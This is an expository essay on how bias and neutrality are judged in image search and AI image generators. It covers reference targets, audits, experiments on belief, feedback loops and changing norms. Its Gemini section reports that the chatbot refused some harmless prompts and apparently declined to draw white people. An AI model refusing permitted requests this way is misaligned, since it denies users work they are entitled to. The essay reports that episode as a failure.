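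The reference population also comes from a particular place and time. Jung and colleagues suggest letting the reference depend on the prompt, so that a generator can draw only men for "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete" without penalty. This works because the prompt specifies the event, but "a doctor" specifies no country or year, and a user in Nairobi may not want results that match American figures.

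Statistics sometimes reflect the injustice that people object to. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) decline to use US arrest records as the target for "a person suspected of a crime" because the records partly reflect how the police work. This objection is weaker for many occupations, where discrimination is only one cause of each group's current share.

Engineers can usefully compare a model's output with its training data. If the output is more skewed than the data, which researchers call bias amplification, then something in the model or its later adjustment must have added the difference. But there is little reason to treat the mix of people in the data as an ideal, because nobody decided that the photographs on the web showed how doctors ought to look. Many companies also keep their training data private, so outsiders often can't calculate the mix.

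A user's stated preference should take priority. Someone who asks for "a female doctor" should be shown a woman, regardless of what share of doctors are women. A prompt that only says "a doctor" is harder to handle because the user hasn't stated a preference and may not have one.

Another aim is equal quality, meaning that a generator should follow prompts and draw faces equally well for every group. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, lists this aim alongside parity and proportional targets. Jin and colleagues tested something close to it with prompts such as "a female lawyer" and "a black CEO". According to their classifiers, the nine models got the person's sex wrong in 0.2% to 6.8% of pictures, but the skin tone wrong in 49% to 75%. Targets for each group's share of pictures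 don't address these errors. But equal quality can't settle what "a doctor" should show, because a generator could draw women doctors well on request and never draw one otherwise.

### Audits of search engines and early generators

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* compared the share of women in Google's image results for 105 occupations with their share of US workers in those jobs. The researchers collected the results in the summer of 2018, used software to label the people in more than 10,000 pictures as male or female, and took the workforce figures from 2017 labour statistics. Women were 40% of the people in the pictures and 46% of the workers. Their share of the pictures was lower than their share of the workers for 57% of the occupations and higher for 42%. The two shares were within five percentage points of each other for only 16% of the occupations.

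Even with a proportional target, whether results count as biased can depend on which population they are compared with. Women made up 10% of the people in the results for "chief executive". According to the labour statistics, women were 28% of American chief executives, but they ran only 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies. The results showed far too few women if the searcher meant anyone who runs an organisation, but about twice as many as they should have if the searcher meant the heads of the largest firms.

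The Pew researchers also found that the pictures were less segregated by sex than the jobs. One sex held at least 80% of the posts in 38% of the occupations, but only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. Women were 2% of plumbers and 9% of the plumbers in the pictures, which is too many by a proportional target and far too few by parity. Part of this apparent diversity may be measurement error, because the software labelled only 88% of a sample of Google's pictures correctly. If it had made mistakes at the same rate for both sexes, it would have labelled about 14% of the people as women in a set of pictures with 2% women. Such errors pull lopsided results towards an even split.

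In 2015, Kay and colleagues at the University of Washington found a shortage of women in Google's image results, which Google later said it had fixed. In 2022, Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah, also at the university, tested the fix. They collected the top 200 images for ten occupations from Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, with and without an extra search term. Google's results for "CEO" now matched US statistics, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women. This is odd because US statistics are a better reference for a query that names the country.

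Shah suspected that Google was fixing one query at a time, which would also explain why results for "black girls" improved while those for "Filipina girls" did not. Feng and Shah tried three ways of reordering the results, and all three reduced large skews, even the one that just shuffled the images. For smaller skews, such as "truck driver United States", only the method that used actual labour statistics helped. Shuffling can break up a block of men at the top of the page, but reaching a particular gender split requires specifying it.

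Early image generators did about as badly as search. Smith and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi found only 8 of 43 occupations (19%) within five percentage points of US workforce figures. Pew Research Center found 16% for Google, though the two studies used different lists of jobs.

### Newer image generators

These audits tested systems that companies have since replaced or changed. Newer audits cover more models and find large differences between them.

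*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators in July 2025 with 75 prompts about people at work. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the test. The prompts covered male-dominated jobs, female-dominated jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype in equal numbers. The table gives the share of men in each set.

| | Male-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Female-dominated jobs |
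|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% |
| All 13 generators | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96.0% | 44.0% | 16.0% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% |

On average, the generators in Contreras's study overrepresented men relative to the workforce in every group of jobs, most of all in the mixed jobs. Contreras concludes that the generators exaggerate stereotypes, which is true of the male-dominated jobs. For female-dominated jobs, the paper's text says the pictures show a smaller share of men than the workforce has, but its averages show a share about five percentage points larger.

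Which generator does better also depends on whether the reference is parity or the US workforce. Contreras scores closeness to parity on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Amazon's Nova Canvas gets 0.78 while Google's Imagen 4 gets 0.43. But across the three sets of jobs, Nova Canvas is an average of 14 points from the US workforce and Imagen 4 only 7. These figures are tentative, since each share for a single model comes from about 25 pictures, and Contreras used four language models to look up the labour statistics.

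Men appear in 46.7% of Gen-4's pictures, which is close to half, but the pictures divide the jobs almost completely into men's and women's. A parity target has to apply to each prompt, because an overall target can hide the stereotyping it is meant to prevent.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tests each prompt against a one-to-one gender ratio. Each of the four models produced 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, and more than 110 of the 120 resulting sets depart significantly from that ratio. Parity was the only standard in this test, so the count doesn't show whether the models exaggerated the workforce's gender imbalances or copied them accurately. A generator that matched the workforce perfectly would also have failed for nurses and plumbers.

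The prompt "a person" avoids most of these difficulties. Women are about half of the population of the world and of most countries, so parity and a proportional target are nearly the same. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 with four such prompts, making 400 pictures per prompt with each model. The labelling software classified 93.7% of Google's pictures as showing women and 70.6% of OpenAI's as showing men. Small changes of wording had a large effect on OpenAI's model, which drew men for 99.2% of requests for "a human being" but women for 72.5% of requests for "someone".

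The software classed about 96% of the people each model generated as white, far above the white share of the world or US population. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older male skew, which is possible, but the study tested only the outputs, so it can't show the cause. These results are biased by every reference that people commonly defend, except perhaps fidelity to some unknown set of training pictures.

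Newer models aren't reliably closer to any target. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5 and 77.3% in 2.1, rose to 81.0% in SDXL, and fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, all four versions showed a smaller share of women than the US workforce. In version 2.1's pictures, 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in the labour statistics. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the audit is better evidence of how models changed over time than of how the best current systems perform.

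### Gemini's German soldiers

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were complaining about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and admitted that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

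BusinessWorld quotes Raghavan as giving two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

A range of people is a reasonable target for "a teacher", but not for a German soldier in 1943, because that prompt already determines most of what the image should show. Gemini mistakenly applied a target meant for underspecified prompts to specific ones. Google's explanation made a similar distinction. 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation 'wrong'* quotes Google's examples of requests for a specific type of person, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog".

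The refusals were a separate failure. If Gemini drew Black people on request but wouldn't draw white people, it failed the test of equal quality, whatever mix of people it aimed to show for other prompts. Jin and colleagues cite the Gemini episode as a reason to check whether pictures match their prompts, and not only count who appears in them. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

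Many prompts only partly determine who should appear. For "a surgeon in 1950s London", an even split between men and women would be inaccurate, but a woman could still appear. To handle the prompt well, a generator must account for the period and roughly who worked as surgeons then. It must also infer whether the user wants a typical scene or has a particular story in mind, which may not be clear from the prompt.

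In August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers who used English. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Google product director Dave Citron cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and "clear product principles". Free users got the feature later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Google's announcement also promised that users would stay in control of the creative process, which gives more weight to what they ask for.

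That helps people who know what they want. Citron's list didn't include what mix Gemini should show everyone else. Balestri's results, from almost two years after the apology, suggest that Google's newer image model showed them little variety, with 94% women and 96% white people. But Balestri used Google's interface for developers, and the Gemini app may behave differently.

### How close is close enough?

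Even if a company chooses a target and announces it, outsiders can't tell whether the system meets it until someone decides how large a miss is acceptable. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because a generator with a 50% chance of drawing a woman in each image will produce exactly 50 women in only about 8% of batches of 100.

Smith and colleagues distinguish between "target fairness", where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, and "threshold fairness", where they also set a limit on that distance to decide whether a system passes. They found that much of the research sets only a target. They argue that this is enough for exploring how models behave, but not for claiming that a system is fair or that a repair has worked. Without a limit, any reduction in the distance can look like success.

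A tolerance band isn't enough either. With Naik and Nushi's five-point band, readers can see how many occupations came close to the workforce figures, but not how many should have. Smith and colleagues cite the study as an example of target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another, which may reflect this ambiguity.

Jin and colleagues do set a limit, adapted from the four-fifths rule that US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring. They call a model biased if a group's share differs from its target by more than a fifth of the target. With a target of 50%, women can make up from 40% to 60% of the pictures, so the earlier set of 30 women and 70 men would fail. It would also fail if the target were a workforce with 20% women, where the range is 16% to 24%. It would just pass if the target were training data with 25% women, where the range is 20% to 30%.

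But the four-fifths rule can produce quite different tests. A split of 40 to 60 passes the test above, but it would fail if the smaller group had to be at least four-fifths the size of the larger, because 40 is only two-thirds of 60. For a model's overall score, Jin and colleagues add up the deviations, divide by the largest possible total and require a result below 0.2. With five skin-tone groups and a target of 20% each, one group could have 5% of the pictures and another 35%, and the set would still pass with a score of about 0.19, even though both groups would be far outside the range of 16% to 24% allowed for each group.

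None of the nine models that Jin and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged below the 0.2 limit for either gender or skin tone. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had the best gender score, 0.36, which corresponds to a typical split of 68 to 32 in one direction or the other. The models missed the limit by so much that its exact value hardly mattered, but it will matter more if models improve.

A target can have a clear limit and still be a poor choice. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely defend their choice of an even split or a match with labour statistics, and treat it as obvious. They also warn that a system can reach 50% women and still serve women badly. For example, a generator could draw equal numbers of women and men as doctors but always put the women in the background.

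### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis leave the choice of target to the user, who declares one before any pictures are generated. It can be an even split, the figures for a particular country or the world, or a mix the user makes up. When the user asks for real figures, a language model looks them up and gives its sources and its confidence. The system then divides the prompt into versions such as "a doctor who is Asian" and uses each version for its share of the pictures. If the target is 20% Asian doctors and the user wants 50 pictures, ten of them come from that version.

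Afterwards, software measures the skin tones in the pictures, and the system reports how far they are from the target. Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts, mostly occupations. For high-status jobs, one version of Stable Diffusion originally gave under 2% of the people dark skin, and an even target raised this to 30%. They measured error by adding up the squares of the gaps from the target, so one large gap counts more than several small ones, and zero is a perfect match. Across all the occupations, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The method also reduced the error in three other generators, including DALL-E 2, though all four generators are now old.

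Setting the number of pictures for each group in advance worked better than asking the model for diversity. Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, raised the error from 0.129 to 0.378 and 0.335 respectively, because they produced too many dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis explain that "dark skin" in a prompt has a strong effect on these models, while "light skin" often has little, since the models already default to light skin for high-status jobs and captions rarely mention it. A developer who only adds words about diversity may therefore overcorrect without noticing.

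Users might most want an audit when they choose workforce figures as the target, but the audit can't fully check those results. Labour statistics count people by race, while the software measures skin tone, and the two don't correspond exactly. So Nizam and Davis can report whether the pictures moved in the expected direction, but not whether they matched the figures. The language model may also get the figures wrong.

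A declared target settles disputes about whether the system did what the user asked. If a user asks for 50% women and gets 30%, the system has failed, whatever theory of fairness one holds. If the user asks for 30% and gets it, a critic can object to the choice but can't say the system malfunctioned. Nizam and Davis claim no more than this. In one stress test, they set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, and 86% of the pictures showed the darkest skin type. A user could just as easily set that target to zero, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use the same controls to exclude a group.

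The choice of target has only moved to somebody else, who may not be well placed to make it. An advertiser can declare a target for a campaign, but the people who see the advertisements have no say, and the pictures may affect what they believe about the job. Many users won't declare a target. In that case, for prompts without reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person", Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types, so the developers have chosen both the target and the categories.

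A user who wants only one picture can't meet a target for the mix of people. If they set a target of 50% women, they will get either a woman or a man, and the 50% can only appear across the pictures that thousands of people request. No single user controls that total, so the company has to choose a default. It could publish the default and a tolerance, and outsiders could then test the system against both and debate whether the default is right.

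## Do skewed results change what people believe?

The pictures a company shows by default for "a doctor" matter more if they change what people believe about doctors. Such an effect would also make bias harder to define. Suppose a company calls a page of results neutral when it matches the public's idea of who does the job. If the company's earlier pages helped form that idea, a skewed page could pass because earlier pages had the same skew. Labour statistics are less vulnerable to this problem as a standard, though pictures could still affect them by influencing who applies for the job.

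Experiments have found that skewed results shift people's beliefs. The shifts seem small for familiar jobs and larger for unfamiliar ones, and researchers have rarely checked whether the shifts last.

### Familiar jobs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson began *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015) with an audit of Google's top 100 images for a range of occupations, collected in July 2013. They paid online workers to label the people in the images as women or men, then compared the results for 45 of the occupations with US labour statistics. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, their model predicted about 45% women in the results. The results also seemed to exaggerate each job's gender stereotype, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance. Both skews reduced the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but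 they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated jobs.

Raters also found pictures slightly less professional and less appropriate when they showed someone of the sex less common in that job. The lower ratings were fair for some pictures, since those of female construction workers tended to be sexualised caricatures. But raters may also have marked people down for not fitting the stereotype, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

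Next, the researchers made pages of eight pictures with different mixes of women and men. Participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the page matched the occupation. They had no general preference for either sex, but they tended to pick the sex that was more common in the job. They also rated pages with more men higher for male-dominated jobs, and pages with more women higher for female-dominated ones. A search company that tuned its rankings with ratings like these would tend to preserve stereotypes. Users' complaints may not reliably reveal bias either, because *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results.

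The last experiment tested beliefs. Participants estimated what percentage of workers in a job were women. Two weeks later the researchers invited them back to look at one altered page for the same job and estimate again immediately. The two weeks separated the first estimate from the page, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasted for two weeks. With everything in percentages, the fitted model was:

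second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women on the page

This is the source of the often-repeated figure of 7%. The figure is easy to misread, because estimates would shift by seven percentage points only if a page of all men were replaced with a page of all women. If two people started with the same estimate, and one saw two women among the eight pictures while the other saw six, their second estimates would differ by 3.5 points.

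Participants already knew a lot about these jobs. The real figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in their first estimates, so they had little to learn from a page. The small weight they gave the page also limits how much a parity target could reduce accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a page with equal numbers of male and female plumbers would raise estimates of women's share by only about three points more than a page showing the true 2%.

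### Unfamiliar jobs

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, studied both the source of the skew and its effects. In August 2021 they searched Google Images for "person" in the local language of 37 countries, using connections that made each search appear local. Countries with more gender inequality in work, education, health and politics tended to have a larger share of men in their results. The correlation was 0.47, and it was 0.50 in a repeat across 52 countries three months later, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. The correlation doesn't show that inequality caused the skew, because countries also differ in language, websites and much else.

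The researchers then used these proportions in an experiment with 130 Americans and four jobs that few Americans know, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Participants guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a mocked-up page of Google results, and guessed again. Most first guesses were "a man". After a page with equal numbers of women and men, 58% of guesses were "a woman", compared with 31% after a page with 90% men. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant from their photographs, and they picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the balanced page than after the mostly male one. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, included pages with 70% women. These pages shifted guesses towards women, and also shifted hiring choices towards women in the experiment that tested them.

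The guesses were reasonable, because someone who has never heard of a peruker and sees ten pictures, nine of them of men, has some evidence that most perukers are men. The hiring choices are harder to defend, because the sex of most perukers is no reason to prefer one applicant to another. Participants had almost no earlier knowledge to weigh against the search results, which probably explains why the effect looks so much larger than the one Kay and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different things. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured only the immediate effect.

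### Pictures, text and age

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of seeing images of occupations and reading about them. In March 2022, 423 Americans each completed 22 Google searches. One group searched for images of occupations, another searched Google News for written descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which sex they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

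On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the text and control groups, which barely differed from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations. For example, the rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. Text and images differ partly because a written description can easily leave out a person's sex.

A rating further from zero may be no less accurate, since some jobs are held mostly by men or mostly by women. But a separate audit in the same paper suggests that the pictures are misleading. Across 685 occupations, men made up 57.5% of the people in Google's images for the average job, compared with 54% in the labour statistics.

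Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired words for men with science and words for women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group immediately afterwards, and was the only group to do so three days later. This is the best evidence here that an effect can outlast the session, but it is weak, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability, the immediate difference between the image and text groups wasn't statistically significant, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive.

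A skew can also involve more than one attribute, such as gender and age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women were younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In their experiment, 459 Americans searched for and uploaded pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded one of a man.

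That gap probably overstates the pictures' effect. Participants chose which picture to upload, and those who already thought of a job as young may have been more likely to choose one of a woman. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower among participants who uploaded a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher among those who uploaded one of a man. Even this comparison isn't fully random, because it still divides the image group by which picture people chose.

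The paper also concludes that image searches amplify bias in hiring preferences. Its main evidence is that people recommended younger hires for jobs associated with women. But those recommendations came from the control group, which saw no pictures of occupations, so they can't show that pictures changed anyone's preferences.

### Generated text and AI labels

The 2025 paper also tested GPT-4o mini, which ran in ChatGPT in 2024. The researchers used it to write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, but each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, a difference of less than half a point over ten years. If an employer used such scores to choose applicants,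 the skew could still affect who gets a job without first changing anyone's beliefs.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants to test how generated text affects people's judgements. Participants saw the faces of young white men and women and chose traits to describe each person, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers already had scores for how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. In two experiments, the advice was a pair of traits the researchers had picked beforehand. In the other two, it was a description that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written around such traits.

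Advice that followed stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotypical. Advice that went against stereotypes removed and even reversed their original bias, but it had less influence than the stereotypical advice. Full descriptions made the counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive than traits alone did. Because all the advice concerned the face on the screen, participants may have followed it without changing their beliefs about women and men in general.

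Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, tested whether telling people that a statement may come from an AI makes them more sceptical of it. In the study, 122 Spanish speakers rated statements about women and men, half of which came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, including one that men need to have sexual relations. Telling participants that some of the statements came from AI, without identifying which, didn't significantly change their agreement with the autocomplete statements. The median was 3 out of 5 with and without the warning. The experiment doesn't show whether reading biased statements changes beliefs, because participants read them in both conditions.

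### How the effects could form a loop

Suppose most nurses are women. Websites publish mostly pictures of female nurses, which search engines index and image generators learn from. The results are at least as skewed as those pictures, and people who see them come to think of nursing as even more female. Some men then decide not to apply, and editors who need a picture of a nurse choose one of a woman. Those pictures become part of the next index or training set, and the process repeats.

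Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, recreated most of such a loop in a laboratory, using a simpler judgement. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and decided whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged sets of faces, seeing the model's answer after giving their own. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50% before they saw any of the model's answers to 61% in the last block of trials. When people replaced the model, the bias didn't grow.

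The model amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched enough of them to create a three-point bias towards "sad", its answers showed the same bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it answered "sad" every time. Random answers contain no other pattern to learn, so always giving the more common one is the most accurate strategy.

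The links in the nurse example have uneven support:

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Society to output | Men's share of results for "person" is higher in more unequal countries (Vlasceanu and Amodio) | Correlation |
| Data to output | A model amplified a small bias in its training answers (Glickman and Sharot) | Experiment on a different kind of judgement |
| Output to belief | Altered pages changed estimates and guesses about jobs (Kay and colleagues; Vlasceanu and Amodio) | Experiments, with immediate effects only |
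| Belief to new pictures | People picked stereotypical pictures for a presentation (Kay and colleagues) | Imaginary task that didn't alter beliefs |
| Belief to norms and careers | None in these studies | Inferred |
| New pictures to the next system | None in these studies | Inferred |

Results from a newer image generator also fit the first link. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job title. Official statistics were available for eight of the 11, and in seven of those, women made up a larger share of workers than they did in the workforce as a whole. The generator roughly followed the labour market in which jobs it showed women doing, but it showed them in very few.

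The experiments measured beliefs about who does a job, and choices between people, so they don't show whether skewed results change norms. They didn't ask whether men ought to become nurses, or whether participants thought others would approve. Beliefs about who does a job could plausibly affect norms, since people follow norms partly because they expect others to. Vlasceanu and Amodio came closest to testing this when they asked who was most likely to be hired, and the altered pages changed those expectations.

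The loop is only one influence on beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research that found gender stereotypes in text weakening over the past century. This decline shows that stereotypes can weaken even when older pictures and texts keep circulating, but it is weak evidence about the effect of search engines, because most of that century came before them.

If the effects of repeated viewing add up, the choice of reference standard could determine how far beliefs drift. Suppose people correctly believe that 50% of workers in some job are women, and a company's pages always show five percentage points fewer women than the company's target. Suppose also that after each page, people's new belief is a weighted average of their previous belief (93%) and what the page showed (7%), and that nothing else affects them. If the target is the labour statistic, belief falls to about 46% after 20 pages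 and can never go below 45%. If the target is whatever the public currently believes, belief falls to 43% after 20 pages and keeps falling, because each drop lowers the target for the next page. An auditor who used the public's current belief as the standard would find the same five-point error every time and miss the growing distance from the real workforce.

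## How does the standard for a neutral result change over time?

The standards for judging neutrality, including public belief, labour statistics, vocabulary and ideas of fairness, can change. A page that nobody has edited can therefore be neutral one year and biased ten years later. People tend to attribute this to "changing norms", but that term covers several kinds of change, which need different evidence and different corrections.

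### Facts, words and moral judgements

What counts as a neutral result sometimes changes because the facts change. Women were about 5% of American lawyers in 1970 and are about 40% now. If the target is to match the share of women in the profession, a page of pictures for "lawyer" with 20% women would have shown too many women in 1970 and would show too few today, even if opinions of women lawyers had stayed the same.

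Sometimes the accepted word for something changes even though the facts about it do not. "Mental retardation" was an ordinary clinical term for much of the twentieth century, but it became so common as an insult that in 2010 the US Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in federal law. "Queer", by contrast, was an insult for decades until activists adopted it as a name for themselves around 1990, though some older gay people still dislike it.

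Words with similar meanings can also acquire different connotations without a law or a campaign. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) compares which words appeared in similar contexts in the New York Times in different years. In 2015, the words closest to "gay" by this measure included "couples", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality". The paper offers these lists only as illustrations. Still, few newspaper readers in 1986 would have found it odd for an answer to say "homosexuals" throughout, and today it can sound hostile.

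Sometimes people also change their minds about what is fair. In 1946 a pollster asked Americans whether a business should lay off a married woman or a less efficient married man. YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* reports that nearly three-quarters chose the woman. When YouGov asked again in October 2025, more than 70% chose the man. People in 1946 presumably assumed that a wife had a husband to support her. That was true of many couples, and most people saw no harm in acting on the generalisation. Now most people would call it a stereotype. The facts have changed too, since far more married women have jobs, so real cases usually involve more than one kind of change.

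Suppose an image generator draws women in 20% of its pictures of surveyors, and nobody ever updates it.

| Women among surveyors | Accepted standard | Target for women | Verdict on the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Proportional | 10% | 10 points too high |
| 20% | Proportional | 20% | Exact |
| 35% | Proportional | 35% | 15 points too low |
| 20% | Parity | 50% | 30 points too low |

As long as people agree that pictures should reflect a group's share of the workforce, whether a set of pictures counts as neutral changes only when that share does, and anyone can check it against recent labour statistics. But suppose the share stays at 20% and people come to prefer parity. The same pictures, which matched the old target exactly, are now 30 percentage points short of the new one, and no one can determine from statistics whether people were right to change the standard.

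Suppose the generator also writes captions and calls the women "lady surveyors". Once readers find that phrase patronising, the output has a fault that counting women and men won't reveal.

When the facts and the standard both change, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed to the change in measured bias. Suppose women make up 20% of the surveyors a generator shows in each of two audits. The first audit uses a proportional target when 10% of surveyors are women, so the output is 10 points too high. The second uses parity when 35% are women, so the same output is 30 points too low, a swing of 40 points. If you update the workforce figure first and the standard second, the workforce accounts for 25 points and the standard for 15. If you update the standard first, it accounts for all 40, because a parity target ignores the workforce. An auditor comparing two years should therefore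 report the gap under each standard separately, or readers may blame the generator for a change in the audit.

### A century of word associations

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, looked for such changes in American writing. They used word embeddings, which assign each word a position in a space with many dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Each decade of the twentieth century had its own embedding, trained on books and other texts from that decade. The researchers averaged the positions of words such as "she" and "her" to get one point for women, did the same for men, and compared how far each occupation was from the two points:

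lean towards women = distance from men − distance from women

Occupations with equal numbers of women and men had a lean of about zero. A lean of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce with about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average lean moved towards zero as women's share of the jobs grew. So some of the apparent decline in stereotyping reflects the change in who held these jobs.

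Workforce shares don't fully explain an occupation's gender lean in the text, though. For an embedding trained on Google News, the researchers also had ratings from online workers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. When they put the ratings and the real workforce shares into the same statistical model, only the ratings still helped to predict an occupation's lean, so the text was closer to what people thought about the jobs than to who did them.

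Adjectives are better evidence about attitudes because there are no labour statistics for them to reflect. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", were once strongly associated with men but became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues compared every pair of decades and found a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States.

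Some associations between individual words and groups of people weakened, while others grew stronger. "Hysterical" was one of the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but wasn't in the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" became more strongly associated with them. Garg and colleagues warn that the rankings of individual words are noisy. In 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive", which are less hateful but still stereotypes. In the New York Times, the association between Islam and terrorism grew stronger after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the 2001 attacks.

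Published writing is an imperfect record of what the public thought, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, and film scripts may be a worse one. In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer survey questions about gender as 734 characters from American films. The characters' answers differed more between men and women, and swung more from decade to decade, than those of real Americans between 1990 and 2019. The model may have caused some of the exaggeration. But anyone who inferred public attitudes from scripts this way would think those attitudes had changed more erratically than they did.

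### Surveys, and the questions that disappear

In the General Social Survey's *fefam* question, Americans say whether they agree that it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. Among those who gave an opinion, agreement fell from 66% in 1977 to 35% in 1994, rose to 41% in 2000, and fell to 20% in 2021. It then rose to 24% in 2022 and 30% in 2024, about the same as in 2012. The size and date of this latest reversal are uncertain because the percentages are unweighted and the survey began taking answers online in 2021.

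The turn in attitudes toward women in politics was easy to miss in advance. Associated Press' *Are Women Just as Suited as Men to Run for Office* (2019) reported that a record 84% of Americans said women are as well suited emotionally to politics as men. But YouGov's *Women and politics* found that the share who thought most men were better suited rose by nine points between 2020 and 2024, and from 39% to 55% among Republicans.

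Changes in social norms are hard to track partly because researchers drop questions once nearly everyone gives the same answer, though those questions could still detect a reversal. IPS Journal's *How women should behave* gives two examples. The American National Election Studies stopped asking whether "women's place is in the home" after 2008, when only 6% agreed. Pew Research Center stopped asking whether women should return to their traditional role after 2012, and titled its last chart on the subject "No Turning Back for Women". The article also cites another survey that did ask about traditional roles. Between May 2022 and November 2024, agreement rose from 28% to 48% among Republican men and from 23% to 37% among Republican women, while Democrats hardly changed.

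American Institute for Boys and Men's *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality* finds no backlash in the General Social Survey, but steadily rising support for equality among young and old of both sexes. The 2024 figures on home and family don't fit that finding well, possibly because smooth curves fitted to decades of answers can easily hide a turn in the last two or three surveys. The institute may still be right about young men in particular, because the recent split seems to follow party more than sex. Age is not a simple guide to future attitudes. Fate-Dixon found that in 2014 some Americans aged 18 to 25 were more traditional on a few questions than people of that age had been in 1994.

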